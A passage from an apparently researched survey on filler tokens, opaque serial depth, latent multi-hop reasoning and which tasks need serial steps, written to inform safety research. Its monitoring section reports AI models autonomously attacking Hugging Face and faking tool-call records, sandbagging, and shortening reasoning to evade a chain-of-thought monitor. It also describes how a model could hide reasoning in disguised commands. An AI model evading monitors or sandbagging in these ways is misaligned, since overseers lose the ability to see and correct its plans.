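Nearly all of the uplift remained. In this case it can't have come from computation on the problem at the filler positions. The researchers suggest that the filler changed how the model distributed attention, or that the greater distance between question and answer mattered.

The experiment covers one model and one task, and the gain was only 3.6 points. In related runs, accuracy with ordinary, unblocked filler ranged from 47.2% to 50.8%, so small differences between conditions may be noise. But the result was similar with ten worked examples in the prompt. Random numbers as filler raised accuracy from 64.3% to 66.4%, and accuracy was 68.4% when the filler had no access to earlier text.

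On another task, which involved counting variables, the same model does seem to have computed something useful at the filler positions. With animal names as filler, Baherwani and colleagues could predict the answer from the vectors at those positions 70% of the time. The comparable figure was 56% without filler and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, which had helped the model much less. But being able to predict the answer from the vectors doesn't prove that the model used that information, and they didn't swap activations between questions as Brauer and colleagues did.

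Filler uplift therefore doesn't have a single cause, and its size doesn't measure how much hidden computation a model has done. For DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, there is direct evidence that the dots hold intermediate results that affect the answer. For Opus 4.5, the evidence is indirect because outside researchers can't inspect its vectors. Still, extra computation is the best explanation for gains of around ten points that appear only when the filler comes after the question. For gains of two or three points, particularly in Qwen3-235B, changed attention is at least as likely an explanation as extra computation.

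### Uplift on problems with several steps

Some of these tasks involve serial steps. In the example with equations, a model has to get from 51 to 102, then to 81, 243 and finally 164. It can't calculate 3 × 81 until it has 81. Yet dots helped DeepSeek V3 most on this task, almost doubling its accuracy.

Four dependent operations are few for a model with about 60 layers. DeepSeek V3 got 31% of these problems right without filler, so it had enough depth for at least some of them. In the logit lens, earlier values in the chain appeared in lower layers and later values in higher ones, with or without filler. Filler only spread them over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared in the positions just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues describe this comparison as a visual one on a single task, but it is the pattern to expect if filler adds width and a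 chain of thought adds depth.

Greenblatt's arithmetic problems are similar. One of them is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means division rounded down. The longest chain is −805, −27, 1836, −1901 and 2034. The remaining operation, 77 + 56 = 133, can run alongside it. So the expression has six operations but a serial depth of five. Nested arithmetic of unlimited length lies outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ, because multiplication can act as AND and subtraction from 1 as NOT, which is enough to write any Boolean formula. The theorem doesn't rule out better answers to expressions with seven operations at most.

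Extra positions can help with a problem like this because each multiplication contains work that can be done in parallel. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 products of single digits, none of which depends on the others. If a model can compute these products in parallel, it may finish the multiplication in fewer layers and have more layers left for the next operation. A model could also compute the same result at several positions, so that one error matters less, although none of these studies shows that models do this.

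How much filler helps also depends on when the model can start the work. A comment under *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* gives the example of a list of capitals followed by a question about the country of the second one. A model can look up the countries while it reads the list, before it knows which one it will need. With "What is 4,817 times 2,936?", it can't start multiplying until it reaches the second number, so without filler almost all the work falls on the last few positions. The multiplication question resembles the 2SUM task that Pfau and colleagues trained small models on, where the key came at the end.

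Width would be a very poor explanation if the longest chain a model could handle kept growing in proportion to the amount of filler, for example if a model needed ten dots per shuffle and could go from 10 shuffles to 100 and then 1,000 just by getting more dots. On the cups problem, ten times as many written steps allow ten times as many shuffles. But when a model checks every path in parallel, as in the earlier example, each additional shuffle multiplies the number of paths by five, so ten times as many dots make room for only one or two more shuffles in each block.

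Even then, the first step would be to check the experiment. The model might have written some reasoning or chosen its own filler, or it might contain recurrent layers, which can use the dots to perform serial steps. Outsiders often can't tell how a commercial model is built.

The existing results look very different. Opus 4.5 gained almost 10 points on arithmetic from counting to 30 and only about 2 more from counting to 100, and it did slightly worse with longer counts. This fits a limit set by the number of layers, but models may just handle long runs of meaningless text badly. The studies kept the number of steps within a narrow range, so they can't show how the uplift changes as chains get longer. He and colleagues came closest to testing this with Qwen3 models, but filler failed on both easy and hard groups.

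## How much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it down

A model's architecture limits how long a chain of dependent operations it can follow before it has to write something down. Researchers test how close a model gets to this limit by asking it questions that it must answer immediately.

### Counting operations between readable steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat everything a model does to produce an answer, including all its forward passes, as one large circuit. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path through this circuit that doesn't pass through a step a person can read. In an ordinary language model, the readable steps are the tokens. A chain of thought lengthens the whole computation, but each written token ends one opaque stretch and begins another, so the opaque depth stays at that of a single forward pass.

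The gates in this circuit work on numbers instead of bits. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, but the depth of any circuit for the model gives an upper bound, and the network itself is such a circuit.

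For a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output, the bound on depth is 9, the sum of the depths of its layers. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds, and applies a function, for a depth of 4. The output layer multiplies and then adds four numbers in two rounds, for a depth of 3.

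Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers. The same method gives these depths for one layer, where T is the number of tokens that attention covers:

| Part of the layer | Depth |
|---|---|
| Attention | 53 + 2 log₂ T |
| Feed-forward network | 28 |
| Rescaling the vector, four times | 68 |
| Adding new results to the old vector, twice | 2 |
| Whole layer | 151 + 2 log₂ T |

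In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, so each has a depth of at most 169 regardless of text length. Attention in the other four covers the whole text. Including the steps at the start and end of the pass, the total depth for a text of T tokens is at most 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, or 4,490 at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens. The bounds for the larger models, at their maximum of 128,000 tokens, are 6,206 for Gemma 3 4B, 8,754 for 12B and 11,662 for 27B.

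Filler tokens affect the bound on opaque depth only by increasing T. Adding 300 filler tokens to a 1,000-token prompt raises the bound for Gemma 3 1B from about 4,450 to 4,453. A 300-token chain of thought raises the bound by the same amount, but it also adds 300 successive passes, which make the whole computation more than a million operations longer.

### Why mixtures of experts score lower, and sometimes higher

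A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward networks in each layer and sends each token to only a few of them. These experts work in parallel, so developers can add parameters without adding much depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote software that calculates the bound automatically, and it gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design with 11 billion parameters in use per token. Gemma 3 12B, a dense model, meaning that every token uses all the parameters, scored 11,268. (The software misses some simplifications, so its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand.)

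The two models differed in more than whether they used a mixture of experts. The mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and Gemma had 48, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. The mixture-of-experts model also had a much shorter input, but that makes little difference.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, got the opposite result with the same software. The 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 scored 21,235, and the 31-billion-parameter dense version scored 13,750. They explain that the software counted a step that sorts tokens by expert, which only makes the hardware more efficient and adds no real depth. In their theoretical formula, both kinds of model have a depth proportional to the number of layers, so a mixture of experts is shallower mainly when it has fewer layers.

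### One model, two very different depths

The definition of "readable" can matter much more than these details. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all together, up to 48 times, instead of writing from left to right. Each revision passes the current tokens to the next, along with a vector for each position that blends the likely tokens.

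| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between revisions are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are unreadable | 608,016 |

The largest figure is 28.6 times Gemma 4's, and the middle one is only 1.1 times. The largest is a worst case, because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

To test whether the blended vectors are readable, Engels and colleagues reduced each one to the tokens that the model gave a probability of at least 3%. The model's scores on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks didn't fall. Even in the first revisions, over 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the final text. The vectors therefore seem to consist mostly of guesses at that text.

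The finished text can still leave out a step that the model wrote down and used. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs it wrote the 3, used it to compute the later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold".

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* applies a stricter rule, counting a step as readable only if it consists of tokens whose meanings the model first learned from human-understandable material. DiffusionGemma's blended vectors fail this test, so Redwood assigns the model a high depth even though researchers can often decode the vectors.

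### What the bound leaves out

A depth of 4,490 doesn't mean 4,490 steps of reasoning. Each layer of Gemma 3 1B uses up about 170 of these operations, mostly on adding up long lists and rescaling vectors, and a model may need several layers to recall one fact. The total also depends on what counts as a single operation. Redwood allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and its approximate formula for a standard transformer is

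layers × (4⌈log₂ vector length⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

With Gemma 3 1B's dimensions this gives 1,976, less than half the other figure.

The calculation also uses only the architecture, so a copy of Gemma 3 with random parameters would get the same bound, even though it couldn't answer questions. The bound is useful for comparing designs, but it doesn't measure what a model has learned to do.

### Using one fact to find the next

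*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) measures what models have learned by using questions in which each fact is needed to look up the next. A two-hop example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86, then that element 86 is radon. In a three-hop example, the model has to name the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. The models had to answer immediately, and always guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

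| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures, since Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. The Gemini results are less certain because Greenblatt couldn't turn off that model's reasoning. He counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that undetected reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

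Adding one dependent step can make a question much harder. With five copies of the question in the prompt, Opus 4.5 added two recalled numbers correctly 85.7% of the time. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, with filler, fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but that seems unlikely to explain such large drops. A model can recall both numbers in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element.

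These failures could have happened even if the models had enough layers. When Greenblatt put tables of all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated the prompt, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every question with two or three hops and over 75% of those with four. It evidently has enough layers for four lookups in a row when it can copy the facts from the text. Recalling them from its parameters may be harder because the layers that store them can be in the wrong order, as in the earlier example about Obama's wife.

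An earlier experiment also suggests that depth isn't the only obstacle. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing anything down, the models could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew, but they couldn't combine two invented facts, even though the number of hops and layers was the same in both cases.

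### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can follow longer chains. Subramani compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*. In one group of questions, the models had to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after the inventor, and the questions identified the city in increasingly indirect ways.

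| How the question identified the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" instead of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. These estimates are rough because he used only 24 questions and ran most of them 20 times per model. But he made up many of the questions, so those probably weren't in Astra's training data.

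Researchers also measure a time horizon, which is how long people need for the problems that a model solves half the time. Without a chain of thought, earlier models had a horizon of two to three minutes, according to Subramani, and it was doubling about once a year. Initial tests on competition mathematics put Astra at about 30 minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also refers to tests by the UK AI Security Institute that suggest a tenfold increase, which would have taken more than three years at the earlier rate.

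A problem that takes a person 30 minutes doesn't necessarily need a long serial chain. The person may spend part of that time trying approaches one by one, which a model can consider in parallel, or doing calculations that a model can split up. Astra still failed on multi-hop questions that, in Subramani's estimate, someone who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

Depth alone doesn't seem to explain Astra's improvement. Astra reportedly runs some of its layers in a loop. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (Arike, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet on a sequential task described in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, Astra could handle about seven times as many steps as GPT-4 and four times as many as Sol. Some of that lead may come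 from statistical shortcuts, because on long but simple versions of the task Astra can sometimes predict the result without doing every step.

Subramani suggests that loops help because running the same layers again gives the model another chance to retrieve a fact stored in an early layer. This would fit the results with lookup tables, where storage order didn't matter. He reports that OpenAI instead credits the model's greater intelligence. The public evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of loops from that of better training.

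### Why long reasoning should be visible

Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue that the depth limit can help with safety. If a task needs more serial steps than one forward pass allows, a transformer has to write down part of its reasoning. Because models learn to write from human text, their words should mean roughly what they appear to mean. A person or another model can then read the reasoning and notice a harmful plan.

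Such monitoring is already useful in practice. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that reading the chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026).

Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested the argument on tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought. They looked for prompts that would let a model hide the relevant reasoning from a monitor without performing worse, but the models struggled to do this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as evidence that the chains are readable, but expect that fine-tuning a model specifically to hide its reasoning would eventually work.

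### Short plans, unreadable chains and deeper models

The argument covers only tasks that need a lot of serial depth. A model can do any amount of parallel work without writing it down, and some harmful behavior may take very few dependent steps. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) takes between zero and three hops, and that escaping from a developer's control takes many more. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection when instructed to. It found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests the risk may be limited to tasks the model can do without a chain of thought.

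Even a long plan might need only a little unwritten reasoning at the start. Arike points out that the models in the Hugging Face incident faked records of their tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software. A model that could work out how to do this without writing it down could then put further reasoning inside a disguised command, where the monitor might not look for it, so it would never have to fit the whole plan into one forward pass.

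The argument also assumes that the written steps stay legible. A row of dots and commas could carry a serial state as well as readable words could, and reinforcement learning rewards useful steps whether or not people can understand them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this pressure is still weak compared with the influence of human text, but that much more reinforcement learning could change that. Researchers can test for this by lightly fine-tuning a model to get it used to paraphrased text, which is a necessary first step, and then paraphrasing its chain of thought. If its accuracy falls, it may have been relying on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words.

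In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could also make it shorten the chain disproportionately, which occasionally let it escape detection. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

Greater depth weakens the argument faster than one might expect. Arike quotes Geoffrey Irving, who asked experts in circuit complexity about it. They agreed that limiting depth helps only if the limit is very low. In the cups problem, for example, the line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their small models predicts that 24 layers are enough for about 300 shuffles and 48 layers for about 10,000. This extrapolates well beyond their data, but whenever a model can merge results in pairs, doubling its depth far more than doubles the length of the chain it can handle. For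 circuit evaluation, where nobody knows of such a shortcut, doubling the depth would allow only about twice as many steps.

Ordinary transformers have been getting deeper only slowly. Redwood Research finds no open-source model that reasons in text with an opaque serial depth above 17,000 by its measure. Loops and latent thoughts could increase depth quickly, since 1,000 latent thoughts in a row multiply it by 1,000. Greenblatt has also raised the possibility that developers could increase the number of loops in a finished model. Redwood's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* therefore asks AI companies to report opaque serial depth regularly and have outsiders verify it.

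### Reading the activations instead

People can monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write down if they can decode its hidden vectors. Researchers have recovered intermediate results from filler positions, and Engels and colleagues did much the same between DiffusionGemma's revisions. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

DiffusionGemma is a favorable case, though, because it builds each blended vector out of the vectors for real tokens, which keeps the result close to something readable. Engels and colleagues had trouble applying the logit lens in the layers between these points, where nothing forces the vectors to resemble tokens. They also distinguish reading a snapshot of a computation from knowing how the model got from one snapshot to the next. A written chain of thought often provides both, because it imitates the way people explain their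 reasoning.

Redwood doubts that reading activations can fully replace reading chains of thought, and predicts that reading activations will work less well as models grow. Nobody has tested that prediction on a large model that does most of its reasoning in hidden vectors. So far, the method has worked only on tasks whose intermediate results the researchers already knew, or on a model whose hidden states mostly held guesses at its own output. Neither condition would hold when monitoring a model for a concealed plan.

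## Which real reasoning tasks need serial steps

3SUM is a clear example of a parallel task and permutation composition of a serial one, but few real tasks have a known complexity class. Written solutions are a poor guide to whether a task needs serial steps, because people write out even parallel work one line at a time.

### A procedure for sorting tasks

1. Write down the intermediate results, and note which other results each one needs.
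2. Find the longest chain in which every result needs the one before it, and check whether it gets longer as the input does.
3. If it does, look for a shortcut. Counting works when the order of the items doesn't matter, or matters only through something countable. Merging neighbors in pairs works when a short summary can replace any stretch of the input, as a single shuffle can replace a thousand.
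4. Compare the number of rounds that remain with the model's depth, allowing several layers for each round.

If the chain of steps is short, or counting can replace it, a model with enough layers can answer immediately. Filler may help when the work needs more token positions than the question provides. If pairwise merging is the best shortcut, the number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the chain, so a deep model can still handle fairly long inputs. If there is no shortcut, the model must write about one step for each link in the chain.

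A task can seem to need serial steps because a shortcut is easy to miss. Suppose a shop's stock starts at zero and changes by +10, −15, +20 and −5, but can't fall below zero. If an order is larger than the stock, the shop ships what it has and drops the rest. The stock goes 10, 0, 20, 15, and computing each figure seems to require the one before. But a circuit can ignore the floor and compute the running totals of the changes, 10, −5, 15 and 10, all at the same time, because each is a separate sum. The final stock is the last total minus the lowest one (or minus zero, if none is negative), which is 10 − (−5) = 15. This method works in constant depth for a list of any length.

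Failing to find a shortcut therefore proves little. A reduction from the cups problem to the task is better evidence.

### A contract and a stock ledger

A model can find two conflicting clauses in a contract by checking every pair. A contract with 40 clauses has 780 pairs, and no check depends on the result of another, so a longer contract needs more checks but not more serial steps. Attention already compares positions in pairs, so a model may not need filler for this task. Some conflicts appear only when three clauses are read together, for example when one sets the payment date, another sets the invoice date and a third allows termination for late payment. The same contract has 9,880 triples, and filler could help a model check them, as it does with 3SUM.

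Tracking stock from a ledger can be easy or hard, depending on what the entries can do. If they only record boxes arriving and leaving, the total is a sum, and the order of the entries doesn't matter. If entries can also swap the contents of two storage bays, and there are at least five bays, tracking the stock is equivalent to the cups problem. Merging 500 entries in pairs takes nine rounds, but no known method keeps the number of rounds constant as the ledger grows.

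Cancellations can be harder still. Take this ledger:

| Entry | Instruction | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive 40 boxes | Yes |
| 2 | Ship 15 boxes | Yes, because entry 3 is not in force |
| 3 | Cancel entry 2 | No, because entry 4 cancels it |
| 4 | Cancel entry 3 | Yes |
| 5 | Receive 10 boxes | Yes |

The stock is 40 − 15 + 10 = 35 boxes, but one has to work backwards from the end to know which entries count. When each entry cancels only the one just before it, counting is enough, because the entries in such a run alternate between in force and void. If entries can cancel any number of earlier ones, an entry is in force exactly when every entry that cancels it is void. Each entry then acts as a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 0. Any circuit can be built from NOR gates, so working out this ledger is as hard as evaluating a circuit, and nobody knows a shortcut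 for that.

The same thing can happen in the contract. If clause 3 applies unless clause 9 does, and clause 9 applies unless clause 14 does, then a model has to work out which clauses are in force before checking them for conflicts.

Language models do learn both shortcuts in the procedure. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained and fine-tuned models to give the order of a set of objects after each of a series of shuffles. They then changed the first shuffle in a list, restored the original vectors for part of the text at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. The part of the list a model had dealt with would double with each layer if it merged shuffles in pairs, but grow by only one shuffle per layer if it worked through them one at a time. The models merged in pairs. Some first worked out whether the total number of swaps was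 odd or even, which they could do in a few layers by counting and which rules out half of the possible orders. Chance largely determined which of these two methods a model learned, and the choice sometimes made a large difference on long lists.

### Where common tasks fall

The table needs two more classes, L and NL. L contains the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. NL is the same, except that the computer may guess and has to be right for only one series of guesses. They fit into the earlier chain as NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P.

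| Task | Known result | Is constant depth enough at every length? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, multiplying or dividing numbers | In TC0 | Yes, proved |
| Counting, sorting, majority votes | In TC0 | Yes, proved |
| Finding pairs or triples that match, if each check is simple | In AC0 | Yes, proved |
| Pooling independent pieces of evidence | In TC0 | Yes, proved |
| A fixed number of lookups in a supplied table | In AC0 | Yes, proved |
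| Evaluating nested true-or-false formulas | NC1-complete | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Tracking five or more objects that swap places | NC1-complete | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Testing whether a string fits a context-free grammar | At least as hard as NC1 for some grammars | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Deciding whether two points in a network are connected | L-complete, or NL-complete with one-way links | No, if TC0 ≠ L (or NL) |
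| Running a program for a polynomial number of steps | P-complete | No, if TC0 ≠ P |
| Evaluating a circuit | P-complete | No, if TC0 ≠ P |

All the results in the middle column are theorems. The "no" answers depend on unproved separations, but a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would settle all of them, because the larger classes all contain NC1.

Independent clues can be pooled in parallel because each one multiplies the odds by its own factor. If a suspect starts at odds of 1 to 4, and four clues change the odds by factors of 3, 2, ½ and 4, the final odds are 12 × ¼ = 3, or 3 to 1, whatever the order of the clues. This no longer holds if the meaning of one clue depends on what the previous ones established.

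Division was the last of the basic arithmetic operations to be classified by complexity. Researchers had constant-depth threshold circuits for it by the mid-1980s, but it wasn't clear that a simple enough procedure could construct them. Lecture notes from IAS/PCMI (2000), a summer school, present an improved construction that also solved the old problem of dividing with only logarithmic memory. Soon afterwards, another proof met the strictest uniformity condition, which limits how complex the procedure for constructing the circuits can be.

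*The Boolean formula value problem is in ALOGTIME* (Buss, 1987) gives a logarithmic-depth method for evaluating nested formulas and proves that the problem is complete. *An optimal parallel algorithm for formula evaluation* (Buss, Cook and colleagues, 1990) extends the method to formulas with numbers. Feng and colleagues observe that some context-free grammars can encode the cups problem.

### Tasks that are easy to misplace

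A question such as "Who was mayor of the city where this author was born?" takes two lookups however large the encyclopedia is, so circuit complexity classes it as a parallel task. A model can still fail in the last step of the procedure, because current models can recall only about two to five facts in a row before they have to write something down.

If the number of hops can grow, the task moves to a different complexity class. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) considers graphs made of at most two chains, where the task is to find the end of the chain that contains a given point. A model can look for the end of a single chain directly, but with two chains it has to work out which of the two ends belongs to the starting point. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer can do this at every length without a chain of thought.

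Checking a proof is very different from finding one. In a formal proof, each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A checker can test all the lines at the same time. If line 50 follows from lines 12 and 31, the checker has to read those two lines to test it, but doesn't need to know whether they passed their own tests. If the proof doesn't cite the premises for each line, the checker can try all pairs of earlier lines in parallel. An informal proof takes more work to check because the reader has to fill in what the writer skipped.

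The main obstacle in searching for a proof is the number of candidates to test, rather than the depth of the computation. Suppose the search comes down to 100 yes-or-no choices. A constant-depth circuit could test all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations in parallel and report whether any of them works, but it would have to be wide enough to hold about 10³⁰ copies of the test. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about problems beyond P in general, where the exponential amount of work matters more than its order. A chain of thought of polynomial length can't solve all searches of this kind unless P = NP. It helps in practice because the model can use a failed attempt to decide where to look next, which it can't do with filler tokens.

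Multiplication, by contrast, looks more serial than it is. It is in TC0, and one method shows how few of its steps depend on earlier ones. To multiply 17 by 23, take the remainders of both numbers after division by 7, 11 and 13. The remainders are 3, 6 and 4 for 17, and 2, 1 and 10 for 23. Multiplying each pair gives 6, 6 and 40, and 40 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 13. The only number below 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 with the remainders 6, 6 and 1 is 391, the correct product. The three small multiplications can be done at the same time, and a constant-depth circuit can also convert the result back to ordinary digits.

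Models don't necessarily learn a parallel method for multiplication. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, accuracy on four-digit multiplication with neither filler nor written steps ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. The problem is the same size for every model, so a low score is better evidence of what a model has learned than of whether the task needs serial steps. The usual paper method, which carries digits from right to left, can also make multiplication seem serial when it isn't.

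### Worst cases and typical cases

A problem's complexity class describes its hardest inputs. Liu and colleagues use Sudoku to illustrate the difference between easy and hard inputs. In an easy puzzle, one can fill in many squares independently, while in a hard one each square depends on others. They acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most instances that come up in practice, and that an approximate answer is sometimes good enough.

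Following objects through a story can encode the cups problem, but most stories don't shuffle five indistinguishable things hundreds of times. If Alice puts her keys in a drawer, then in her coat, then on the table, a model can find them just by looking up their latest mention. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), models with only 410 million parameters tracked entities in natural narratives as accurately as people did. People and smaller models were less accurate in more complicated situations, but current models with about 70 billion parameters were not.

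Models do less well on other tests. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes pretrained transformers' ability on an earlier benchmark as real but limited, and notes that training on code improves it significantly. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) found that models older than GPT-4 and Llama 3 understood the tasks and got the first updates right but often failed after a certain number of steps. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did better, especially with a chain of thought. These tests isolate state tracking, whereas a natural story offers many other clues to where things are.

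How much serial work a task requires may also depend on how it is written down. Merrill and colleagues prove that following a chess game is NC1-complete if each move gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to. They put a rook and four queens on the top row and turn each shuffle of five objects into a fixed series of moves. The usual notation also names the kind of piece, which may make the game easier to follow.

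For some tasks, however, typical inputs are as hard as the worst ones. For example, He and colleagues show that, under their assumption, filler fails on almost all long random lists of shuffles. Whether the worst case matters therefore depends on where the inputs come from. A warehouse's log of every exchange of bays over a year is much closer to a random list of shuffles than a novel is.

### Where written reasoning raises accuracy

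A chain of thought should help a lot on tasks that need many serial steps and little on tasks that need few. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On the knowledge test MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Most of the benefit came from carrying out calculations rather than planning them. They found no overall gain on MuSiQue, whose questions take several hops, which fits the point about short, fixed chains.

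These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the broad pattern has lasted. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarizes a later benchmark in which extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but helps little or not at all in 72 domains of simple questions.

Averages over whole subjects can't show that serial depth is the reason. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, sorted the problems within a benchmark by how many steps they take. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B on 800 problems from GSM8K:

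| Calculations in the problem | Number of problems | Immediate answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

When a model doesn't write out its steps, its accuracy falls sharply once a problem needs more than three calculations, but it hardly changes when the model does write them out. The gap was about as large when Kurtulush used versions of the problems with different names and numbers, so memorized answers don't explain it.

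A limit on depth would produce this pattern, but other explanations also fit. Kurtulush counted all the calculations in a problem, including any that could run in parallel, so the longer problems also contain more total work. The two conditions differ both in the amount of computation and in whether the model can read its own results, and the study had no filler condition to separate these. The study also labels GSM8K as P-complete, which means little for problems that take two to eight steps.

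Kurtulush took the hypotheses from a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, who proved, without relying on a conjecture, that a transformer with L layers can't compose L functions in sequence if its vectors are too small for the length of the prompt. The theorem doesn't separate TC0 from NC1, because it limits the size of the vectors. It also can't explain the results, because Kurtulush calculates that it would start to apply to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at prompts of about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens.

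Higher accuracy with written reasoning doesn't prove that a task needs serial steps. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models on factual questions, most of which ask for a single fact. Letting the models reason first still raised accuracy, and questions labeled as complex gained no more than simple ones. The researchers also replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the original length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered.

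The repeated sentence never helped as much as real reasoning. The rest of the gain seems to come from related facts that the model mentions while reasoning. When Gekhman and colleagues gave the model a short list of these facts and turned its reasoning off, it kept most of the benefit. These facts make the answer easier to recall, but they aren't steps in a calculation that produces it.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) supports this explanation. Reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3, although both kinds of question take one step. Classifying emotions in text has no obvious chain of steps either. Yet in *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), reasoning helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on a fine-grained version of that task and had mixed effects on simpler ones. In these cases the gain depends on how hard the question is, and hard questions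 don't always need many serial steps.

A lack of improvement from reasoning is just as ambiguous. Across 12 vision-language models in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), reasoning raised scores by almost 14 points on two tasks, lowered them by almost 9 on judging volumes, and changed the average by less than one. Such models may misread the picture, which more steps can't fix. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy on letter-by-letter tasks that the models nearly always got right without it, apparently because longer outputs varied more in format.

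*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) used questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, nested up to four levels deep. At the deepest level, a model solved 49 problems only with reasoning, 39 only without it, and 58 both ways. If the model had needed serial reasoning steps to handle the nesting, it should have solved few problems only by answering immediately.

A more informative experiment would compare immediate answers, filler tokens and chain of thought on problems with the same total number of operations but a growing number that must be done in sequence. For a serial task, only chain of thought should stay accurate as that number grows.

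### How much of ordinary reasoning is shallow

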